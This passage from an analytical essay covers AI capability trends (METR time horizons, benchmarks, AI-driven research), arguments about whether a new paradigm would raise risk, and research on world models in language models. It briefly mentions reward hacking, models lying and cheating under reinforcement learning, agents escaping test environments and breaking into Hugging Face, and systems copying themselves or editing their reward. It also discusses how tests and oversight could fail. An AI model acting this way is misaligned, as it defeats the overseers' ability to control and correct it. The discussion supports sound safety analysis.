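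| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | at least 16 hours | |

The rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of about 270, or eight doublings in three years. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that it estimated had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This affects the 2025 figures in the table, but at this pace 20% is only about six weeks of progress.

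The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts. METR calculated 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. After a year at these rates, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 58, 110 or 280 hours, so forecasts that extrapolate METR's chart can differ almost fivefold.

The most capable agents also became harder to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When it added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the last entry in the table is a lower bound. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, objected that the long tasks were few and mostly of the kinds that laboratories train their models to do, such as hacking exercises and machine-learning problems. One or two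 extra successes could then raise a model's horizon significantly without any broad gain in ability.

In a later analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily at most other lengths. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This makes the early growth in the series less impressive and the growth since early 2025 more impressive.

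*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's stronger testers may also have taken on the harder tasks, an untested possibility that would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. The speed of growth is thus better established than any claim that a particular model can do "16-hour tasks".

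On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with results from longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

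### Benchmarks that ran out

AI models have also saturated tests designed to stay hard. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reissued Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50.

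ARC-AGI-2 comes closer to testing the ability that Marcus and Sutskever find missing. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule and apply it to a new grid. Leading models scored below 10% when the nonprofit ARC Prize released the test in March 2025. Google reported 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The best score with ARC Prize's standard harness on the interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, rose from under 1% to 62.7% between March and September.

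These results refute the claim that current methods could not pass such tests. They are weaker evidence about agents, because puzzles and mathematics problems are complete questions with definite answers, while an agent at work often has to work out what it is being asked to do.

### How much AI research AI does

Agents that could do AI research would speed up the development of better agents and might find whatever method current ones lack. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. A model's share of the code is also a poor guide to the speed of research,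 since a laboratory can write much more code without learning more from it.

An outside assessment by METR followed on 5 November. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their conclusions; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or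 3 times the old rate.

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within twelve months, but was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Until recently, skeptics could cite the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic did not claim a sustained doubling of research speed. Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. METR's report has largely superseded this evidence.

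However, outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A critic quoted by Mother Jones said that the report "is missing too much". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR found such self-reports hard to interpret.

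The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of Anthropic's gain on the public record came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. OpenAI's figures show no doubling. iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that, by OpenAI's own version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% faster. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although one said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

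### From the trend to the danger

METR's report convinced some people that catastrophe could be very near. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that systems produced by such a feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization". Mother Jones, which quotes her, notes that most people in AI safety still expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

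A rising benchmark score measures only some parts of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates three parts: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the report gives strong evidence for the first. The second is less certain because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and extra labour is of little use if it has to wait for them. Staff who feel 12 times as productive have only doubled the pace of progress, which may be due to a shortage of chips, or they may simply overestimate their productivity. The doubling refutes the claim that such a shortage prevents any large speedup, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but thinks the runaway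 acceleration that might follow is far from inevitable.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' abilities using records of the company's own research instead of benchmarks. It estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run and serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

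Naam reads these data as refuting the popular forecasts. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, with the OpenAI figure already allowing for badly specified tasks and faulty tools. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap comes from METR's method, which times people who are new to each task. An expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, but that would explain only part of the gap. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

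The same records show faster growth at a 50% success rate. If three and six hours represent the lengths of the two groups of tasks, METR's formula gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling in roughly five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. At 80% success, the formula gives only about 13 minutes in March and 17 in October, which agrees with Naam. The calculation is rough, with only two points for each month, and OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents. But it suggests that the length of tasks agents can sometimes complete is growing much faster than the length they can complete reliably. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months or so, it would reach 16 hours on OpenAI's research work around the end of 2027, about 21 months after Mythos Preview reached at least that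 level on METR's tests.

An agent can also succeed at a task without doing good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. Testing another company's model on one of the questions gave a similar result. Two cases cannot establish a general rate of failure, but they fit METR's finding in November that models are weak at designing useful tests.

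For skeptics, such results explain why benchmarks rise so fast. The automatic scoring that lets METR run a thousand attempts also lets laboratories train on a million. Mathematics has the strictest checker. *AI #196*, by Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic used Claude to cut its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Nobody has such a checker for choosing a research direction. METR accepts much of this criticism. The agents it tests do worse on messy tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. 80,000 Hours'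 *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

The objection about checkable tasks is strong against forecasts of general human-level ability but weaker against forecasts of harm. Breaking into a computer is a checkable task, since an attacker can see whether it worked, and cybersecurity was already one of METR's three main kinds of task. An agent could therefore become dangerous in that field while remaining poor at choosing research questions. A system that had to keep people from stopping it might also need the kind of judgment that is harder to check.

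Two posts on the forum LessWrong, *METR Time Horizons* and *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, give a specific reason the exponential trend could slow. Laboratories spent little on reinforcement learning before 2024, then raised its share of their computing budgets very quickly. That share cannot keep multiplying once it is a large part of the budget, so growth should return to something like its earlier pace. *METR Time Horizons* expected this in 2026 or 2027. In response to the more general objection that the trend may slow, METR says it has seen no sign of slowing. It also says that fitting an S-shaped growth curve to early data gives wildly different ceilings after small changes in the data, so the record so far cannot show where growth would stop.

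A return to the old pace would delay a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) by only about a year. From 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach that length in about ten months if it doubled every 89 days, and in a little under two years if it doubled every 196 days.

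## Whether a new paradigm would raise or lower the risk

Extrapolating METR's trend only makes sense if current methods keep improving. If the skeptics are right, dangerous general agents need a method nobody has found yet. Many skeptics treat this as good news, but some people who agree that a new method is needed do not, because it might arrive soon or produce systems that are harder to control than LLMs.

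### How soon a new method might arrive

Lindy's Law, which Scott Alexander used on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 to estimate the wait for a new method, gives an idea that has led its field for t years a chance of t/(t + x) of leading for at least x more. The rule assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the idea's reign. If the whole reign lasts T years, the elapsed fraction t/T is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The reign has more than x years left exactly when t/T is below t/(t + x), and the chance of that is t/(t + x). The chance that a successor arrives within x years is therefore

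1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x).

This equals one half when x = t and one quarter when x = t/3, which gives Alexander's nine and three years for an advance as large as the transformer. Alexander notes that people who expect LLMs to reach AGI unaided think it will take about three to five years. The formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 27 years, which fits his argument less well.

The calculation uses only one fact about AI, a date, so the result depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the median stays at nine years but the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, the point at which the cumulative chance reaches 25% moves only from 3 years to 3.7. Changing the rate matters more. Alexander's list of landmarks has large advances in 1967, 2010 and 2017, an average gap of 25 years. A constant rate of one every 25 years gives an 11% chance within three years and moves the 25%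 point to about seven. Doubling the yearly chance of a breakthrough in Alexander's formula puts the 25% point at 1.4 years, and halving that chance puts it at seven years. Across all these versions, the chance of a comparable advance within ten years ranges from 31% to 78%. A skeptic who is confident that the new method is decades away needs evidence beyond the fact that it has not arrived.

The choice of which breakthrough starts the clock changes the answer even more.

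| Advance that starts the clock | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

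Choosing a row means guessing how big the missing piece is, which is the point in dispute. Alexander starts from the transformer because LeCun and Marcus usually name LLMs as the point where the field went wrong. Some researchers at Anthropic would choose a row nearer the top. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said that continual learning may be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The methods published this autumn fall short of that, since they are still experiments and at least one does not accumulate what it learns.

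Breakthroughs may also get harder to find as a field uses up its easy ideas. Alexander replies that growing fields attract more researchers, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has grown unusually fast. He therefore treats the rule's estimate as an upper bound on the wait. But the wait can be much longer than the estimate. In 1970, the rule would have given even odds of a successor to networks with several layers by 1973, and on Alexander's own list the successor came in 2010. The field was far smaller then, but a large group of researchers can still get stuck.

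### Idle computing capacity

Skeptics might still hope for a long gap between a method's discovery and its dangerous use, since the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. Alexander answers that companies spent most of those years scaling up and have now done so. If someone invents a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train it with enough computing power for a model the size of a human brain.

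The point is strong, but it assumes that the method runs well on chips that companies bought for LLMs. A system that had to learn by acting in the physical world might instead be delayed by a lack of robots or good simulations. Even then, engineers would start with experience that nobody had in 2017, from running very large training jobs.

Alexander also argues that laboratories have little reason to adopt new methods while LLMs are still improving. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing alternatives, after which scaling would resume where it left off. This is hard to reconcile with his use of Lindy's Law, which assumes that the next breakthrough will arrive by chance over years. Laboratories can produce it within months of needing it only if one of the existing proposals works. LeCun's cautious five-year estimate suggests that his own proposal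 is not ready.

### Byrnes's sudden learner

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn how to make brain-like AI safe, is at least as skeptical of LLMs as LeCun. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he writes that more data, reinforcement learning or surrounding software will not take them to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He also thinks that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% or less is wildly optimistic.

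Byrnes points to the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. The cortex, the brain's outer sheet, consists of about 100 million similar units, which he argues all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The plan for the whole brain fits in the genome, and people with that same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that LLMs lack. On this view, a company that wanted AI to do industrial design would not need to collect data or build special training exercises, because a copy of the general learner would pick up the job as a person does.

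He guesses that training such a system from scratch to human level would need about one consumer gaming graphics card. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treats the human brain's computation as a good upper bound, and he acknowledges that a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is orders of magnitude higher. His figure is at most a thousandth of what developers used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A data centre that needed 100 days to train it could do a thousandth of that, 2 × 10²², in about two and a half hours, if the work divided neatly among its chips.

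Byrnes also expects the change to be abrupt. He estimates that 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two years of calendar time, would separate a system that looks irrelevant from superintelligence, whereas *AI 2027* forecasts millions of person-years for the path it describes. He attributes the difference to how the two kinds of system learn. An LLM becomes useful early because it imitates human text, and then it approaches the limit of what people have written. A brain-like learner has to work everything out for itself, which he compares to AlphaZero learning chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the work is in reaching the level of a skilled human, and the same method then surpasses that level with little further effort.

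If Byrnes is right, the usual warning signs would fail, because the new systems would be less impressive than LLMs until shortly before they became superintelligent, and their developers might never release a weaker version. Regulators could watch every large data centre and still miss most of the tens of thousands of groups able to train such a system. Byrnes also complains that researchers trying to replace LLMs describe their work as a contribution to safety, with words such as "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks they are sincere, but that their work is the most dangerous in the field. In his view, the new method will probably arrive between 2030 and 2050, so he disagrees with the skeptics much less about when it will arrive than about its consequences.

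A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes that a new paradigm would produce superintelligence suddenly. They expect weaker and less efficient versions of any new method to come first, and the idle data centres would make those versions usable early. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research. The commenter also notes that the core of modern LLMs can be explained in about 30 pages, yet getting from there to present models took many years. Chess and Go programs also took years to pass through the range of human ability. From the training record of AlphaZero and its relatives, the commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a climb of 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, takes 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI that matches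 top human experts, they expect slower gains of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times more.

Byrnes answers such arguments by saying he cannot think of anything that would let the new method do impressive work yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. The strongest candidate for such a limit is the inefficiency described in the reply. The brain shows that an efficient learner is possible, but engineers may still find an inefficient version first, as they have in most of computing.

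### What safety work would carry over

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the good behavior of present LLMs is real but comes from a source that a new method would lack. In pretraining, a model that sees what people write learns to write the same thing. Ordinary people mostly aren't hiding a plot behind their decency, so a model that copies it from their text mostly isn't either. Byrnes contrasts this with someone who has no social instincts and sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream and learns something about what Ahmed wants, but gains no wish to queue or to treat Ahmed well. A learner driven only by reward would likewise learn about the people it observed without gaining any wish to imitate them or treat them well.

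Byrnes illustrates how much LLMs owe to imitation with invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human preferences and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. He credits imitation with 99% of the improvement, but his figures give 95% when counted in factors of ten, with 47 from pretraining and about 2.5 from later training. The exact share matters less than how it is changing. He thinks that reinforcement learning rewards whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating, and cites users who found that reasoning models do more of both. The more of an LLM's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the less protection its human habits provide.

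Training on human preferences would probably not carry over to a system that starts from random weights. In an LLM, it selects among behaviors that pretraining supplied, often with a penalty for moving far from the original model, and the new system would have no such behaviors. Developers could instead train a program to recognize conduct that people dislike and use it as the only reward, but Byrnes objects that this signal cannot distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught". Problems that occupied researchers in the 2010s would return too. One old game-playing program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. A chatbot rarely takes a request so literally because it has learned what people usually mean, but a reward function is code that does not include that knowledge.

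Tests before release would be much less useful, because a system that keeps learning can later work out how to do things it could not do when tested. The conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume one fixed base model. Supervision by weaker AI would also work less well. Byrnes imagines a system that has spent six months building a company. A weaker supervisor that checks one decision in a thousand cannot judge that decision without the knowledge the system gained over those six months, and acquiring that knowledge would change the supervisor too.

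The effect on readable reasoning is less certain. Developers can currently read the steps a model writes before it answers and check them for signs of bad intentions. Byrnes's 2026 essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* bears on whether this could last. It defends the claim in its title with a thought experiment in which an LLM is trained on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then given textbooks on the subject in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not get beyond the textbooks. In his view, it reads everything afresh for each token it produces, with the same weights and a fixed number of layers, too few to build one unfamiliar concept on top of another. Any notes it wrote would only act as more textbook material. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she studies, and he calls her notes "incidental and optional".

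Other participants replied that a model could write explanations suited to itself, which it would grasp quickly on the next reading, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write better ones. According to Byrnes, nobody had run the experiment. The result would matter for safety as well as forecasting. If the critics are right, a model can learn new concepts by writing notes that people can inspect, whereas if a capable learner keeps its new understanding in its weights, as Byrnes argues, an overseer who reads the notes will miss most of it.

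Protections that do not depend on how a system thinks, such as closed test environments, limits on access and the means to shut a system down, should best survive a new paradigm. A cleverer system would still test them harder, and OpenAI's agents had already escaped badly built test environments by July. Work on how reward shapes goals would also become more valuable then. Byrnes notes that a constant learner would be easier to correct in one respect, because it gets a corrective signal after each action, whereas an LLM with fixed weights may meet a situation unlike its training and go on behaving badly. The signal comes too late for actions nobody can undo, such as the system copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward.

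### Reasons for relief

Those who welcome the need for a new method have three main arguments, the simplest of which is that it would give people more time to prepare. By Alexander's own figures, there is an even chance that the new method will take more than nine years to arrive. The transformer is only nine years old, and nearly everything developers know about steering chatbots is more recent. A plateau in LLMs would also leave people with cheap, fairly well-understood tools for finding security flaws and helping with research. Byrnes would prefer a later arrival too, but he doubts that people would use the extra time well, because he estimates that more than 95% of those working on AI safety and governance expect LLMs to develop smoothly into superintelligence. It is also hard to prepare for a system that does not exist yet, since researchers learned much of what they know about LLMs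 by experimenting on them.

A new design might also let programmers specify its goals explicitly. Evolution could shape people's desires only indirectly, by selecting the drives that then shaped those desires over a lifetime. Byrnes expects programmers to write the drives of a brain-like system directly, which removes a step, so he thinks the problem is less hopeless than some of his fellow pessimists do. He also thinks a very capable system could care about how it acts as well as about results, like a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend. He guesses that the genome builds compassion into the human reward system with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. If so, a short solution exists, but nobody knows what it is. LeCun's plan to build objectives and guardrails into his systems has the same gap.

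The most attractive possibility is a world model that predicts the results of actions without choosing any itself. People could ask it what a drug or a policy would do and make the decision themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, proposes something similar under the name Scientist AI. But a pretrained LLM also only predicts, and developers turned it into an agent by adding reinforcement learning and a harness. It is not much harder to write a program that tries many actions in a world model and carries out the best one. Such a system therefore stays safe only if everyone who has one refrains from turning it into an agent.

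### The assumptions that decide between them

The most important disagreement is over whether a new method could start from human text. According to the reply to Byrnes, almost any method allows developers to mix in imitation, and they would do so to get results sooner. A reader of Byrnes's later post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* adds that a system built on imitation might keep human-like goals even as it became superintelligent. If these critics are right, the new systems would develop from existing ones, more gradually and with some of the same habits. Byrnes replies that people imitate because they want to, and that a brain-like learner would have no mechanism that turns what it observes into what it does. Commercial incentives support his critics' prediction, since a company that already owns a capable LLM has little reason to start from random weights. But a mixed system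 would be only partly reassuring, because reinforcement learning could erode the habits learned through imitation, as Byrnes thinks it does now.

The computing power needed for the first working version would determine who can build it. If it needs a large cluster, a few companies will have it first, governments can find them, and weaker versions will give some warning. If it needs only ten good chips, controls on data centres will do little, and a single careless group could cause the harm. Byrnes bases his low figure on estimates of the brain's computation, which don't show how inefficient an early imitation would be.

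Whether a new paradigm would raise the risk also depends on how safe current LLMs are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls most of them "pretty well aligned". If that is right, a change of method would lose an advantage that developers gained partly by luck. The agents that broke into Hugging Face make that advantage look smaller, and anyone who reads the incident as evidence that LLMs are already hard to control has less reason to fear a replacement. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes expects a ruthless system unless researchers invent new techniques. A long delay would therefore make a new paradigm safer only if somebody invents those techniques before it arrives, and they would have to do so mostly without a working example to study.

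## Do language models have world models

LeCun says that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions because they have no model of the world. Researchers have tested this for several years, and their results seem to conflict, partly because their experiments measure different things. One experiment may show that researchers can read information about the state of the world from a network's internal activity. But the network's predictions may not depend on that information, just as a program can write a log file that it never reads. Even a representation that the network does use may be too inaccurate to rely on when conditions change. An agent needs accuracy in new conditions, which is the hardest of these properties to test.

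A clean test requires a world whose true state the researchers know at every moment, so most of the experiments use board games, street maps or simulated planets.

### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour, so which moves are legal depends on the whole position. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves, each written as a square such as F4. They did not give it the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they retrained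 it without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers looked for the board inside the network by training probes, which are small separate classifiers. A probe takes the network's activations, the numbers computed at a given layer, and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on 26.2% when it used activations from an untrained network, so the low error depended on what the network had learned in training.

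Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that linear probes work well if they are trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong description of the world.

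Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used the board. They chose a square and changed the activations x in small steps until the probe reported a different disc there:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures the mismatch between the probe's reading and the board they wanted, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit at several layers because later layers partly restored the original position. If the network ignored the board, its predicted moves should have stayed the same, which would have produced an average of 2.68 errors per position when compared with the legal moves on the edited board. The actual average was 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, editing reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned the answers for those boards from examples, so this is strong evidence that it used the representation.

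In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. The models had learned similar features of the board. The result is therefore not limited to one network, though it depends on the training games. When Li and colleagues used about 140,000 championship games instead of random ones, illegal predictions rose to about 5%, and the best probe misread over 9% of squares.

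### Directions without a map

A network can make legal moves while representing almost nothing about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Connect 4 played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

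Their stricter tests rest on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. Two states of a system are different exactly when some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other. If two routes lead to the same corner, a network with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both (the compression test). If they lead to different corners, it should allow some continuation after only one of them (the distinction test).

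Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after randomly altering the map's distances, and one on random wandering. By older measures, the first network had learned the map. It gave a valid route for 99% of new trips, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

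They then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the network continue.

| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
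| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A perfect map would score 1.00 and 100% throughout. The shortest-route network's training routes averaged about 40 steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step puts at least one detour into roughly a third of trips. The network failed on about the same share of trips, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin the route.

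They also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. Even the wandering network's map included nonexistent flyovers and streets labelled north-west that ran east. When they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real city, so occasional slips alone do not explain the distortions.

Yet the network with this distorted map handled detours well. It was trained on journeys from many places in many directions, whereas the other two were trained only on efficient trips, which never included recovering from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games coped with forced moves and one trained on championship games failed at once. Examples of skilled behaviour apparently teach a model little about situations that skilled people avoid. Pretraining on text by competent people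 may have the same weakness, though reinforcement learning with tools lets a model practise recovering from mistakes.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general LLMs on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 for compression because it often gave different verdicts on which further statements were possible when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is better evidence that a language model can answer correctly with an incoherent world model than evidence about today's systems.

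Later work on the taxi task suggests that some of the failure came from the network having too few layers. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used 48 layers instead of 12, with about the same number of weights, and found substantial gains. Wider layers barely helped. Tracking a position through dozens of turns takes many steps of computation, and each layer adds one. The evaluation left out trips that needed longer planning than the training routes, so its scores are not directly comparable with the originals. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) used the same benchmark to test whether predicting several tokens at once gives a more coherent map. Neither study used a model that could write down its position after each turn, as present reasoning models can.

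### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where planets would be, and Newton later explained why. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same advance. They trained one on simulated solar systems, and it forecast orbits accurately even in systems it had not seen. They then gave it a small set of examples showing the force on a planet at points along its path, and it had to predict the force elsewhere. Under Newton's law,

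F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

the force depends only on the two masses and the distance r between them. A learner that already represented this law would need few examples to apply it. The network's predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they got a nonsensical one. The formula also changed with the sample of solar systems.

The reasoning behind the test is that a learner with little data falls back on what it already assumes, which they call its inductive bias. For worlds with a finite number of states, they assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, train the network briefly on a few examples, and record its guesses ŷ for other inputs. Over many rounds they calculate

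R is the probability that the model makes the same prediction for two inputs that are in the same state, and D is the probability that it makes different predictions for two inputs that are in different states.

A network that always gives the same answer scores perfectly on R and zero on D, so both measures are needed. When Vafa and colleagues applied the method to Othello, networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the board itself. This limits what can be concluded from editing Othello-GPT's board representation, because a network can use such a representation to choose legal moves without relying on it when it learns something new about the game.

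*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the orbit failure to how the data was fed to the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word with a random initial code, so neighbouring points in space started out no more alike than distant ones. Even after the network had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear readout of the codes recovered the true coordinates only roughly (R² of 0.86, where 1 is exact). Without accurate coordinates, the network cannot accurately calculate the distance r, or the gravitational force, which depends on 1/r².

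In small experiments on a simpler wave, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

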